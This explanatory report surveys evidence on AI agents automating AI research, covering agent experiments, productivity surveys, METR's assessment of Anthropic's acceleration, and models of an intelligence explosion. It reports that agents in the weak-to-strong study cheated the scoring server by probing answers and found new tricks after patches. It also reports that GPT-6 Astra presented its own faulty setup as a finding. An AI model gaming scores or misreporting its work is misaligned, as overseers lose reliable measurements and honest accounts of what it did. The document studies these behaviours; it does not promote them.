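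The comparison somewhat favours the agents. If the two researchers worked eight-hour days, the agents put in about seven times as many hours. The agents could also submit answers to the scoring server as often as they liked, so they could tune their methods to the test. Some cheated. One trick was to change a single answer, resubmit and see whether the score went up, which revealed the correct answer. The researchers hadn't predicted the tricks, and when they patched the system, the agents found new ones. The researchers disqualified the entries in which they caught cheating.

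The best method also worked on two new kinds of task. According to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), it recovered 94% of the gap in mathematics and 47% in coding, still twice as much as the human-tuned methods recovered. The second-best method recovered 75% in mathematics but made coding performance worse.

Wen and colleagues tried one of the agents' ideas on Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's production training system. The improvement was only half a percentage point, which could easily have been chance. They tested no other ideas, and this one wasn't the agents' best, having recovered 78% of the gap in the original experiment. They suspect that they applied it too crudely, but they also think that the agents' ideas tend to exploit quirks of the models and data they were developed on.

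In a more encouraging follow-up in August 2026, Anthropic had agents develop training methods to reduce common faults in AI models, such as deception and flattery. The best method still worked on a model 4.5 times larger and did better than ideas from experienced researchers. This shows that agents' discoveries can carry over to moderately larger models, although frontier models are far larger than any in these experiments. The agents also had a score to work towards again, because there were benchmarks for the faults. In the weak-to-strong study, Anthropic had deliberately chosen a problem with a single objective measure of success, and it acknowledges that most problems in AI safety are much messier.

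### Open questions with no score

Before 2026, the main way to test agents on messier research was to send AI-written papers to conferences for anonymous review. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) argue that acceptance is weak evidence. Peer review is so inconsistent that NeurIPS, a major conference, would reject about half of its accepted papers if it repeated the review. Developers can also submit many papers and announce only the ones that are accepted.

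Kirgis and colleagues instead gave agents the central questions from two research teams' unpublished papers, so the agents couldn't look up the answers. One question was about the personas that language models adopt and how well people can control them. The other was how to detect when the data fed to a model for spreadsheet-like tables have changed in character. A human author of each paper graded the agent's attempt as a conference reviewer would.

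The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 to spend on the model, and extra computing for experiments. People fixed a software bug, extended the deadline by a day, and asked for clearer writing, but did not help with the research.

Both papers failed. On a scale from 1 to 6, the one on personas got a 2 and the one on data got a 1. The second agent tried a few ways of detecting a change from the model's internal workings, found that none worked, and concluded that no such method would help. Viet Nguyen, who graded the paper, called that conclusion "a huge leap".

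The agents did much better at the engineering. They reviewed the literature, fixed faults on rented machines and ran hundreds of experiments. Nine of 11 collaborators surveyed beforehand had expected them to get stuck on errors they couldn't resolve. The graders also thought the agents' first hypotheses were reasonable and similar to their own early ideas.

When those ideas ran into difficulty, the agents dropped promising hypotheses after small tests on artificial or hand-picked data and moved on to less interesting ones. The agent working on personas planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. Both agents had AI reviewers for their drafts, which found many of the same flaws as the human graders. The agents' own reviewer never recommended acceptance. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims, and neither started again with a new approach,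 though both had more than half of their model budget left.

Two papers are a tiny sample, and the graders knew that an AI had written them and may have preferred their own approach to the question. Kirgis and colleagues disclose that some of the core team are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is imminent. But the failures don't seem to be specific to one model or scaffold. When the researchers repeated the data question with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in its own scaffold, it made most of the same mistakes, though it used more realistic data and spent its whole budget in just over two days. They couldn't test Anthropic's strongest model at the time, Fable 5, because Anthropic had limited the model's abilities in frontier AI research.

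Epoch AI has tested newer models on its own staff's work. *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026) describes 11 tasks, ranging from designing graphics to drafting short research articles. Epoch graded six models against the standards it applies to employees. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the best models in the October round, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the criteria on average. Hong found that the newer Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra also fell short of Epoch's standard for employees.

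A model that scores 65% may still be unable to do 65% of the job, because the criteria it misses may be the hardest ones. For example, models could suggest promising research directions but struggled to turn them into workable experiments. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra gave the models it was testing too little room to answer, so 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then reported these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. Hong and colleagues found that models generally did better on clearly defined tasks, such as coding and data analysis, than on open-ended ones.

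Epoch's test may understate progress. Its staff removed a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 could usually do it acceptably on the first attempt. If Epoch keeps removing tasks that models have mastered, scores on the remaining tasks will stay low even as AI takes over more of the work.

### Choosing the next step

The failures on open questions are mainly failures of research judgement, and Anthropic has tried to measure part of this skill. It picked 129 moments from early 2026 sessions in which its researchers and Claude investigated an open-ended problem, such as why a training run kept crashing. At each moment, the researcher had taken a detour that set the work back. Anthropic gave various Claude models only the session up to that point and had them propose a next step. Another copy of Claude, which was also given the outcome of the session, then judged whether the proposal was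 better than what the researcher had done.

The best model in November 2025, Opus 4.5, beat the researcher's choice 51% of the time. By April 2026, Mythos Preview did so 64% of the time. Anthropic had picked 129 moments when the researcher had chosen poorly, and any sensible alternative has a good chance of beating a choice already known to be bad. The results therefore don't show that Claude has better judgement than Anthropic's researchers.

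On the 127 moments when the researcher had chosen well, by contrast, the models' proposals won only about 20% of the time. If a share x of all decisions were detours, the two results imply that the model would have the better proposal in roughly 0.64x + 0.20(1 − x) of cases. This passes 50% only when x is above about 68%, so a researcher who always followed the model's advice would do better overall only if more than two thirds of their own decisions were detours. Real decisions don't divide neatly into good ones and detours, but Anthropic's researchers surely choose well more than a third of the time.

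Hindsight distorts both figures. The judge knew how the researcher's choice had worked out, but nobody had tried the model's proposal. When the researcher's choice had failed, an untested alternative would look attractive, so the 64% is probably too high. When it had succeeded, the alternative would look unnecessary, so the 20% may be too low.

The rise from 51% to 64% is more informative, because the models faced the same moments and the same kind of judge. It amounts to about 17 extra wins out of 129, so some of it could be chance, but it suggests that newer models are better at spotting a way out of a dead end. That would help a researcher who already suspects something is wrong. It is still a narrow kind of judgement, because in every session a person had already decided that the problem was worth investigating, and Claude did not have to find a better one.

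### How much of AI progress needs judgement

Anthropic disputes the objection that agents in these experiments are automating the easy part of research and leaving people with the part that matters most. It argues that breakthroughs such as the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, are years apart, and that most progress in between is incremental. Researchers scale something up, see what breaks, fix it and try again. Anthropic cites Thomas Edison's remark that genius is 1% inspiration and 99% perspiration, and argues that AI is increasingly automating the perspiration.

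Agents might not need good judgement, because they can try so many ideas. Anthropic suggests that they could "brute force" their way to findings that a researcher with excellent taste would have reached more directly. Wen and colleagues question whether taste is needed at all if the result is what counts and agents explore a wide enough range of ideas. Karpathy's loop supports this view, since it made real improvements even though about 97% of its ideas failed. Athanor does too, because its agents matched a commercial model without inventing a major new method.

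But trying everything works only when each experiment takes little time and compute and the score is reliable. A company that can run 700 five-minute experiments still can't train 700 frontier models, so it has to use much smaller experiments to choose a few ideas to try at full scale. Small experiments can mislead, as they did with the weak-to-strong method, which failed to improve Claude Sonnet 4. Choosing which small results to trust takes judgement, and a mistake can waste a full-scale training run.

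Making many attempts doesn't guarantee variety either. Athanor's four agents all settled on the same main source of data within an hour. In the weak-to-strong study, agents without separate starting directions soon converged on similar ideas and recovered just under 70% of the gap. They reached 97% only when people gave each agent a different starting point, though a vague one of perhaps a sentence was enough.

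Routine research also requires more judgement than Edison's percentages suggest. A researcher has to notice that something has broken before fixing it. GPT-6 Astra didn't notice, and mistook its own faulty setup for a discovery. An agent that makes such errors will produce some wrong results, and it can produce results much faster than people can check them.

Anthropic's argument is more convincing as a claim about speed. If people choose the directions and agents do most of the rest, each person can steer far more research, even if the agents' judgement never improves. The experiments with fixed scores support that. But an AI that builds its successor without human direction would have to supply the judgement itself, even if judgement makes up only 1% of the work. Kirgis and colleagues say they don't know how much frontier development depends on open-ended research of the kind their agents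 failed at, or how much consists of improving known scores.

Research judgement may also turn out to be an ordinary skill that models learn with training. Anthropic compares it to explaining why a joke is funny, which AI systems used to do badly and then learned. However, reinforcement learning needs a way to score good judgement. The AI reviewers in the Kirgis experiment are a possible starting point, since they found many of the flaws that the human graders did. If such reviewers were reliable, developers could use them to train agents to do better research. But both papers they reviewed were bad, so the experiment did not test whether they would recognise a good one.

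## How much AI is speeding up AI progress

Agents now do much of the routine work of AI research, but that doesn't necessarily mean better models arrive much sooner. An agent can write a program in a tenth of the time a person would need, but the training run that follows still takes just as long. Coding speed, research output and the rate at which models improve can therefore increase by very different amounts.

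### From faster code to better models

If an engineer who used to spend ten hours writing a program now spends one with an agent, coding has become ten times faster. Uplift is how many times more a person or team produces with AI than without it. The engineer's uplift will be less than ten if they also have to attend meetings, read results and decide what to build. Acceleration is how many times faster AI capabilities improve than they did in some earlier period. It is usually smaller than uplift, because better models also require chips, and working faster doesn't give researchers more of them.

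Amdahl's law connects coding speed with uplift. If AI makes a fraction f of the work s times faster and leaves the rest alone, the whole job speeds up by a factor of

1 / ((1 − f) + f/s)

| Share of the work that AI speeds up | That share goes 10 times faster | That share goes 100 times faster | That share takes no time at all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8x | 1.98x | 2x |
| 75% | 3.1x | 3.9x | 4x |
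| 90% | 5.3x | 9.2x | 10x |

If AI makes half the work ten times faster, the whole job goes only 1.8 times faster. Making the same half 100 times faster raises the total only to 2.0, but making nine tenths of the work ten times faster raises it to 5.3. Agents that take over new parts of research therefore speed it up more than agents that write code even faster.

Converting uplift into acceleration requires another, less certain formula. Researchers need computing power to test their ideas, so if everyone works twice as fast on the same chips, experiments have to wait. In a July 2026 note, Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, cites a rough rule from Ryan Greenblatt, who also studies AI progress. Under this rule, the speed-up in research equals the speed-up in labour to the power 0.55, times the growth in computing power to the power 0.45. With the same chips, researchers who work three times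 as fast would speed up research about 1.8 times, and they would have to work about 3.5 times as fast to double its pace.

Acceleration also differs from uplift in its baseline, which is another period rather than the same work done without AI. A company that doubled its staff and chips could speed up its progress without using AI, so a faster pace is little evidence that AI helped until someone has ruled out the other causes.

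### What eight times as much code implies

Amdahl's law assumes that people keep doing the same mix of work. Anthropic's engineers evidently haven't, since they were merging eight times as much code per day by the second quarter of 2026. If they had previously spent half the day coding and had kept the same ratio of code to other work, even instant coding could only have doubled their output, because the other work would have filled the whole day. They must now be producing far more code for each unit of other work.

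Economists describe this kind of shift with the elasticity of substitution, which measures how readily people replace one input with another when their relative prices change. Applied to time, if writing a given amount of code takes 1% less time relative to other work, the ratio of code to other work rises by σ%, where σ is the elasticity. The elasticity is zero for left and right shoes, since an extra left shoe is useless on its own, and high for butter and margarine. At an elasticity of 1, people write enough extra code to keep spending the same share of the day on it.

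Kwa used this idea to infer researchers' uplift from the eightfold rise in code. He assumed that coding used to take half their time, that AI helps only with coding, and that researchers divide their time in whatever way produces the most research. He calculated the uplift for a range of elasticities.

| Elasticity of substitution | Coding speed-up per hour | Share of time now spent coding | Uplift |
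|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | about 114x | 3.5% | 2.56x |
| 0.5 | 23.3x | 17% | 2.75x |
| 1 | 8x | 50% | 2.83x |
| 2 | 4.8x | 83% | 2.91x |
| 3 | 4.2x | 95% | 3.07x |

Surprisingly, the uplift hardly changes whether code is useful only alongside other work or can largely replace it. In the first case, researchers would write eight times as much code only if coding had become extremely fast, which would leave them plenty of time for everything else. In the second, they spend nearly the whole day coding, and a fourfold or fivefold speed-up is enough to explain the extra output. Kwa dismisses the lowest elasticities, where code is least able to replace other work, because Anthropic's researchers surely spend more than 3.5% of their time coding.

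This stability is partly luck, because the estimate is least sensitive to the elasticity when code output has risen by a factor of e², or about 7.4, and the eightfold rise happens to be close to that. Anthropic's later figure is more than 45 times as much code per engineer in the third quarter. For a 45-fold rise, the same equations give an uplift of 3.7 at an elasticity of 0.5 and 12.2 at an elasticity of 2, so the later figure is much less useful for estimating uplift unless somebody can measure the elasticity.

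The calculation also gives new and old lines of code equal weight. When Kwa assumed that AI speeds up low-stakes code much more than critical code, the uplift fell to between 2.3 and 2.7. AI may also use more lines to do the same job. In a METR trial from early 2025, ten developers wrote 1.83 times as many lines when they could use AI (95% confidence interval 1.22 to 2.57). Correcting for that lowers the uplift to roughly 2. But if AI makes the rest of a researcher's work even 1.3 times faster, the simple estimate rises from 2.8 to 3.2. Kwa's final estimate is about 2.5.

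Others at METR disagree with his assumptions and his conclusion, and even moderate adjustments weaken the result. If AI-written code is 1.5 times as long as it needs to be and half of it does nothing for research, the eightfold rise falls to 2.7-fold and the uplift from coding to about 1.6.

The most doubtful assumption is that researchers divide their time well. Kwa infers the value of the extra code from people's choice to write it. But people also write code because agents have made it easy and fun. He describes colleagues at METR who redo a project's entire statistical method for one sanity check. At Anthropic, some of the new code presumably goes into products, which earn money without improving the next model.

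Anthropic said in April 2026 that AI's contribution was "well short of" a sustained doubling of its overall pace of progress. An uplift of 2.5 to 3 would not contradict that, because under Greenblatt's rule an uplift of 2.83 would make research only 1.77 times faster.

### How much faster people think they are

Researchers' own estimates of how much AI helps them are unreliable, because people are bad at judging this. In the early-2025 trial, METR randomly chose which tasks 16 experienced open-source developers could use AI for. The developers took 19% longer with AI, yet believed it had made them about 20% faster. They used tools from the Claude 3.7 Sonnet era, so the slowdown is not evidence about current agents. The gap of about 40 percentage points between the believed and measured effects is still a reason to distrust self-reports, although some of it came from the developers' inexperience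 with AI.

METR began a follow-up in August 2025 with more developers and newer tools, but *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (2026) explains that METR decided the data were too unreliable to use. Developers chose which tasks to submit, and any task could be randomly assigned to be done without AI, so they held back the ones they least wanted to do by hand. One developer told METR about avoiding tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 hours without it. AI helps most with tasks like these, so leaving them out probably makes it look less useful than it is. Some people nevertheless shared the follow-up as proof of an 18% productivity gain, a misreading that *METR’s developer productivity research* (2026) corrects.

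Because experiments had become harder to run, METR surveyed 349 technical workers, including engineers, researchers, academics and founders, between February and April 2026. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. When METR asked about value, the median answers were lower: AI made their work 1.4 to 2 times as valuable, depending on how the question was worded. Speed and value can differ because a researcher may use AI to build an interactive dashboard in an hour instead of a week, but the dashboard adds little if the project didn't need one.

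Even the value figures may be too high. METR examined seven people who had claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more questions. It could inspect the public work of two, and was confident that both had exaggerated. METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of any group, perhaps because they knew about the earlier trial. The sample was also far from random. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed replied, and they may be unusually keen on AI.

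Anthropic's staff report larger gains. In a March 2026 Slack poll of 130 people about the preview of Claude Mythos, the median estimate was a fourfold increase in output. Redwood Research responded in *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* by asking what the question had been and how long people had spent answering it. *My picture of the present in AI* gives much lower estimates of the speed-up in engineering work at OpenAI and Anthropic, 1.4 times at the start of 2026 and about 1.6 times a few months later.

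The Slack poll was bigger than Anthropic's previous surveys, which had fewer than 20 respondents. In May 2026, METR reviewed the company's February risk report and concluded that its survey results were of little use as evidence about risk, because of the small sample, the framing and the coarse answer options. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no".

By October 2026, Anthropic staff claimed that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster on average. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), they voted with emoji reactions in informal Slack polls, and METR treated the result as very loose evidence. The rise from four to 12 times in seven months probably reflects some real improvement, but the two polls differ too much for a precise comparison.

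### METR's assessment of Anthropic

Working out the speed of AI progress from an estimate of uplift always takes a further step. METR tried to measure that speed directly. From August 12 to October 29, 2026, the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff studied Anthropic from the inside. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that they interviewed about 15 employees and reviewed data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, but Anthropic let METR use its models for free, mostly to analyse the data.

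Anthropic could refuse individual requests from METR, and METR neither asked for nor received the chance to try unreleased models. But it did get those models' benchmark scores and the dates when most employees could start using them. The dates matter because a model can help with research for months before the public hears of it, if it ever does.

METR measured progress using Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many benchmarks into one score. Anthropic's scores on this index have risen about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

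The confidence interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, not the choice of models or the assumptions built into the index, which can matter just as much. The index has no natural unit, so whether a rise from 150 to 160 is as big an improvement as a rise from 140 to 150 depends partly on the assumed distribution of difficulty across the benchmark tasks. When METR varied such choices, its estimates ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and Brinsa adds that most of the alternatives fitted the data about equally well.

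The assumed date of the change in trend can make an even bigger difference. When Anthropic analysed its scores in April 2026, it found that progress had sped up 1.86-fold if the change came with Claude Opus 4.5, and 4.28-fold if it came with Opus 4.6, released less than three months later. The second figure was based on very few models, and the rise since then has been much less steep.

Anthropic may instead have made one big leap with Mythos and then returned to its old pace. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thinks the public models' scores alone were consistent with that view, but that the newer internal models' scores rule it out. A leap combined with a lasting speed-up is harder to rule out. In *dprkay's Shortform* (2026), the pseudonymous writer dprkay redrew METR's graph and found that a jump at Mythos, followed by progress at 1.63 times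 the earlier rate, also fit the data quite well. The analysis was informal and used only a handful of points, but a lasting speed-up of 1.6 times would have quite different implications from one of 1.9 times.

When METR included models from every developer, the estimate fell to 1.4. METR offers two explanations. Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated how good its models were, in which case some of the later rise was the scores catching up with the models' actual ability. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do, in which case adding the competitors makes the comparison worse. The public evidence isn't enough to tell which is right.

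METR based its overall judgement on more than the index. Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks, which have clear instructions and results that someone can grade. They would not have been surprised by a true figure of 1.3 or 3. The team chose those two numbers by judgement rather than calculation, though some readers have treated them as a confidence interval. The estimate also provides little information about open-ended research, where agents have done worst in experiments.

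### How much of the acceleration comes from AI

*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute could not explain the acceleration, but was much less sure about the remaining causes. METR thought factors other than AI had probably played a large part in late 2025, but guessed that by October 2026 AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration. If Anthropic's pace has doubled and AI supplies 80% of the increase, then without AI's contribution Anthropic would still be progressing about 1.2 times as fast as before.

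The interviews suggest how AI might have this effect. One researcher recalled that some ideas used to go untested because each took a day or two to code, and said that staff now test far more ideas with AI. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest reason for the speed-up. Anthropic's staff had no consensus on AI's share, which suggests that even people who can see all the evidence are guessing at the 80%.

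If AI really has doubled the pace, it must have raised researchers' output by much more. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) estimates how much more. She works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the redacted evidence. Models improve through better algorithms and more training compute. If training compute grows as before, algorithms have to improve two to three times as fast to double the overall pace. Finding better algorithms takes both labour and compute for experiments. If these matter equally, labour has to increase by the square of the speedup in algorithms, or four to nine times. Researchers also use up the easy ideas sooner when they work faster, so Cotra suggests that by now AI may have to multiply their labour by about 10.

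She points out that this is close to the 12-fold gain that Anthropic's staff reported. The agreement is weak support, since METR itself put little trust in the polls and Cotra's figure could easily be off by a factor of two or more. Under Greenblatt's rule, an uplift of only 3.5 would double the speed of research, partly because the rule leaves out the training compute that Cotra includes. Kwa's uplift estimate of 2.5 is below both figures, but it describes the second quarter, and Anthropic's code output per engineer has risen several times over since then. Either uplift grew very quickly during the summer, or the acceleration due to AI is smaller than METR's central estimate.

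Outsiders can't resolve this with the evidence they have, because Anthropic redacted METR's reasons for attributing most of the acceleration to AI. METR could state its main conclusions, and it published a table of the important evidence that it could and couldn't discuss. It conceded that readers have to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal". Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who oversees its safety policy, accepted that the redactions made the work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive.

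Publishing the redacted evidence might not end the argument, because METR says that much of it had several plausible interpretations and that researchers at both organisations were unsure what to make of it. But publication would let independent experts test the 80% figure, the most important number in the assessment for judging whether AI is beginning to improve itself.

### What Anthropic had told the public

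*Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blogger's reading of the company's report, says that Anthropic rated the danger from automated research as "low" but was less confident in that rating than before, because its models had reached the top of its best task-based tests. In the public version of the report, Anthropic acknowledged that AI had made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2".

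The factor of two matters because Anthropic's safety policy uses it as a threshold. By Cotra's summary, the company crosses the threshold if it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest rate sustained before AI contributed much, and AI could plausibly be the cause.

METR read a private version of the risk report that was less definite. Brinsa reports that Anthropic's central estimate in that version was just below two, and that the company thought this was more likely too high than too low but found it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's leading indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

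METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from its models of July 15 was low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed the early-warning threshold. The disagreement is about how a company should report an estimate that sits on a threshold, with a margin of error extending well to either side, more than about the size of the acceleration, since 1.97 and "not yet 2" are practically the same number. A reader of the public report would have had little idea how close to the threshold Anthropic thought it was.

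Early in November, Anthropic wrote in a securities filing that it might "imminently meet" the threshold. In an amended filing on November 10, it said it had met the threshold. It based this on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress, rather than on what it had observed from current models. Forecasters also revised their dates after METR's assessment.

### Why Google DeepMind reported no speed-up

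Google DeepMind, by contrast, found no significant speed-up in its AI progress in October 2026, even though AI wrote most of its production code, Decrypt reported in *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). Its internal index of capabilities had risen at a steady rate. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, which the company attributed to more computing power and organisational investment. About 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer the work or contribute to it.

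Google counted code changes and Anthropic rated kinds of work, so the 88% figure doesn't show that Google's agents are less autonomous than Anthropic's. People also make the request and approve the result even in the 26% of Anthropic's work rated AL4, and Google might well count some of that as steering.

Differences in measurement may also explain part of the difference in acceleration. Google used its own index, and progress that is steady on one index can be accelerating on another that gives more weight to programming or mathematics. METR's estimate depends heavily on internal Anthropic models, and on a baseline that may include an unusually slow period for the company. A speed-up of 1.1, the bottom of METR's range, would be almost impossible to distinguish from no speed-up. The figure of 1.4 for all developers together could mean that Anthropic sped up a lot and some of its competitors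 did not, although METR's two explanations would also account for it.

The companies may also differ in how much AI speeds up their work. Under Amdahl's law, two laboratories with similar shares of AI-written code can get very different results if one has also sped up the design, debugging and analysis of experiments while the other still does those by hand. Anthropic might also gain more from faster labour if its researchers were short of time while Google's were short of chips. Neither company has published enough to test either explanation. Google's result is also self-reported, whereas METR at least had the chance to look at Anthropic's data and disagree.

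Google's position soon became less clear. In an interview published on November 29, senior Google DeepMind executive Koray Kavukcuoglu called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the lab's recent gains, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). He used the term loosely, to mean AI that helps build its successors.

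The situation may have changed in the weeks between the two statements. Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic's documentation for Claude Opus 5.5 put the speed-up at 1.5 or more only about six weeks before METR put it at two. Kavukcuoglu may also have been talking about something else. AI could help a company prepare, test and release models more often without making each year's improvement any larger. It could also have become a major cause of progress while the overall rate stayed the same, if other sources of improvement had slowed. Google could tell these possibilities apart by dating each internal model from when its staff began to use it, as METR did for Anthropic, and letting an outside evaluator check whether the trend has changed.

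## Whether faster research would feed on itself

If AI doubles the pace of AI research, progress might continue at the new pace, or the better models might speed up research again, and their successors again, until years of progress took months. Researchers call the second outcome an intelligence explosion. METR's estimate that Anthropic's pace has roughly doubled fits either outcome, because a faster pace doesn't show whether the next gain will come more easily than the last.

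### The argument since 1965

Good imagined an "ultraintelligent machine" that far surpasses every person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so this machine could design a better one. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, quotes Good's conclusion that "there would then unquestionably be an 'intelligence explosion'". Ord adds that each new machine must also be able to design a better one, a step Good left implicit.

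Even with that step, Good's "unquestionably" is too strong. If a machine is twice as good at design as its predecessor but the next improvement is three times as hard to find, progress slows even though machines are doing all the work. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) criticises Good on these grounds and distinguishes full automation from self-sustaining acceleration, in which AI progress keeps speeding up without any growth in staff, chips or other outside inputs.

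The current version of the argument does not need a machine that beats everyone at everything. It needs AI that can replace human researchers at AI research. It usually also assumes a fixed stock of chips, because companies can use better software almost immediately, whereas new chips and data centres take years. As Chan and colleagues present it, the argument has roughly these steps:

1. AI learns to do all the work of AI research as well as experts do, at about the running cost of today's models.
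2. Companies already have enough chips to run far more AI researchers than they have human ones.
3. The AI researchers find better algorithms, data and training methods without needing more chips.
4. The better software lets the same chips run more AI researchers, or more capable ones.
5. The research workforce grows fast enough to outweigh the increasing difficulty of the remaining problems.

Chan and colleagues support the claim about chips with a rough calculation. OpenAI can generate about 10 trillion tokens (words or word fragments) a day, and in one set of research tests, models used about 500,000 tokens for up to eight hours of work. They estimate that this is equivalent to 20 million researchers, with a range of 2 million to 200 million. An agent good enough to replace an expert might use many more tokens, but even a tenth of the low estimate would far exceed the few thousand researchers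 at a leading company.

AI researchers were divided on a similar argument before agents could do much research. In the 2023 survey behind *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), the median respondent gave that argument a 41–60% chance of being broadly correct, the same as in 2016. Most of the remaining debate is about the last step and whether a fixed stock of chips would allow the third.

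### A model of the feedback

The usual model comes from the economist Charles Jones, who developed it in 1995 to describe technological progress in general. Let A be the level of AI software, such as how much useful work a company can get from a given amount of computing, and let R be research input. The percentage growth rate of A is proportional to

R^λ · A^(−β)

The exponent λ measures how much faster software improves when research increases. At λ = 1, doubling research doubles the rate of improvement, and λ is lower if researchers duplicate each other's work. The exponent β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. At β = 1, each doubling of the software level halves the growth rate that the same research effort produces.

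If AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips, doubling A doubles the number of AI researchers those chips can run. R then rises in proportion to A, and A's growth rate is proportional to A^(λ−β). Progress speeds up only if λ exceeds β. The table shows what happens when β is 1 and the first doubling of A takes a year.

| | λ = 0.8 | λ = 1 | λ = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length of each doubling relative to the last | 1.15 | 1 | 0.87 |
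| Length of the fifth doubling | 21 months | 12 months | 7 months |
| Time for five doublings (a 32-fold gain) | 6.7 years | 5 years | 3.9 years |
| Time for ten doublings (a 1,024-fold gain) | 20.2 years | 10 years | 5.8 years |

At λ = 1.2, progress feeds on itself, but this would be hard to tell at first because the second doubling takes more than ten months and the pace of progress takes nearly four years to double. *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, a simulation by Forethought, a research group that studies the effects of advanced AI, assumes that half of recent AI progress came from more computing. If that is right, and the number of chips stays fixed, software would have to improve twice as fast as before to keep AI progress at its recent pace.

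Progress could also start much faster than in the table, which assumes that AI has already taken over the research. If millions of AIs replaced a few thousand human researchers, the first doubling might take far less than a year. Later doublings would then start sooner, but λ and β would still determine whether they get shorter or longer.

### How quickly ideas get harder to find

In most fields, new ideas get harder to find over time. Chan and colleagues cite *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) as evidence that computer hardware, agriculture and drug development have all needed substantially more research labour to keep progress at the same rate. That alone doesn't rule out an intelligence explosion, because better AI software, unlike a better variety of wheat, can add to the workforce that improves it. An explosion would depend on whether this added labour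 is enough to outweigh the growing difficulty of finding new ideas.

Chan and colleagues take their estimates from *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025). Its central estimates of λ/β for three subfields of AI research range from 1.2 to 1.9, so progress would speed up in all three. The averages across the subfields are λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, so each doubling takes about 76% as long as the one before. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, the pace rises tenfold in about 17 months. A year of progress at today's rate would then take about five weeks.

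These estimates are very uncertain. The 90% intervals for λ/β are 0.73 to 2.09, 0.38 to 2.71, and 1.07 to 3.21, so in two of the three subfields the data also fit progress that slows down. A λ of 1.40 is suspicious because it implies that doubling the number of researchers makes progress 2.6 times as fast. Ord treats 1 as the maximum, since researchers who work at the same time get in each other's way. With λ = 1 and the same λ/β, the tenfold acceleration would take about 23 months instead of 17.

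The data are also crude. Ho and Whitfill measured research labour by counting people who had published in a field, which is inaccurate if neighbouring fields contributed ideas and grew at a different rate. Computing power was growing rapidly during the same years, so some gains attributed to software may have depended on more chips. That would make the estimates of λ/β too high. But most estimates leave out improvements in post-training and scaffolds, which could make them too low. Ho and Whitfill warn that the debate relies on weaker data and assumptions than most people realise, and call for experiments. AIDE², a small test of whether gains compound, was inconclusive.

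Cunningham and colleagues instead ask whether today's models improve research enough to sustain an acceleration. They assume that research effort and the efficiency of AI algorithms have both been tripling each year, so research effort must roughly double for efficiency to double. Their figures also imply that doubling efficiency adds about 4.5 points to a model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index. To sustain the acceleration, that gain must roughly double research effort, or increase it by about 15% per point.

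Cunningham and colleagues estimate that each point has actually raised engineers' productivity by about 9%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was released in February 2025, when AI had little or no proven effect on engineers' productivity. Anthropic's staff later reported a fourfold gain, which is about 9% per point, compounded. They think the fourfold figure is too high, which would put the true effect even further below the threshold for self-sustaining acceleration. But they also expect the effect per point to be rising, so they don't rule out crossing that threshold in the near future.

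The threshold is less certain than this comparison suggests. Cunningham and colleagues list a published estimate in which algorithmic efficiency grows tenfold a year instead of threefold. Using that figure and changing nothing else lowers the threshold to about 7%, which is below the 9% estimate. The threshold could also be higher, because research effort may have been growing much faster than assumed, in which case each unit of effort is producing less progress. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used for internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months.

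Newer surveys don't settle the matter. The gains that Anthropic's staff reported tripled between March and October 2026. That increase would exceed 15% per point only if the company's best model had improved by fewer than about eight points over the same period, and the polls are too informal for such a precise calculation.

### Whether a shortage of chips would stop it

In the growth model above, labour is the only research input. If AI labour becomes almost free while the stock of chips stays fixed, a shortage of computing for experiments could slow research. How much it does so depends on the elasticity of substitution, which here means how easily more thinking can replace experiments.

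With an elasticity of 0.5 and equal weights on labour and computing, research input is

1 / (0.5/labour + 0.5/computing)

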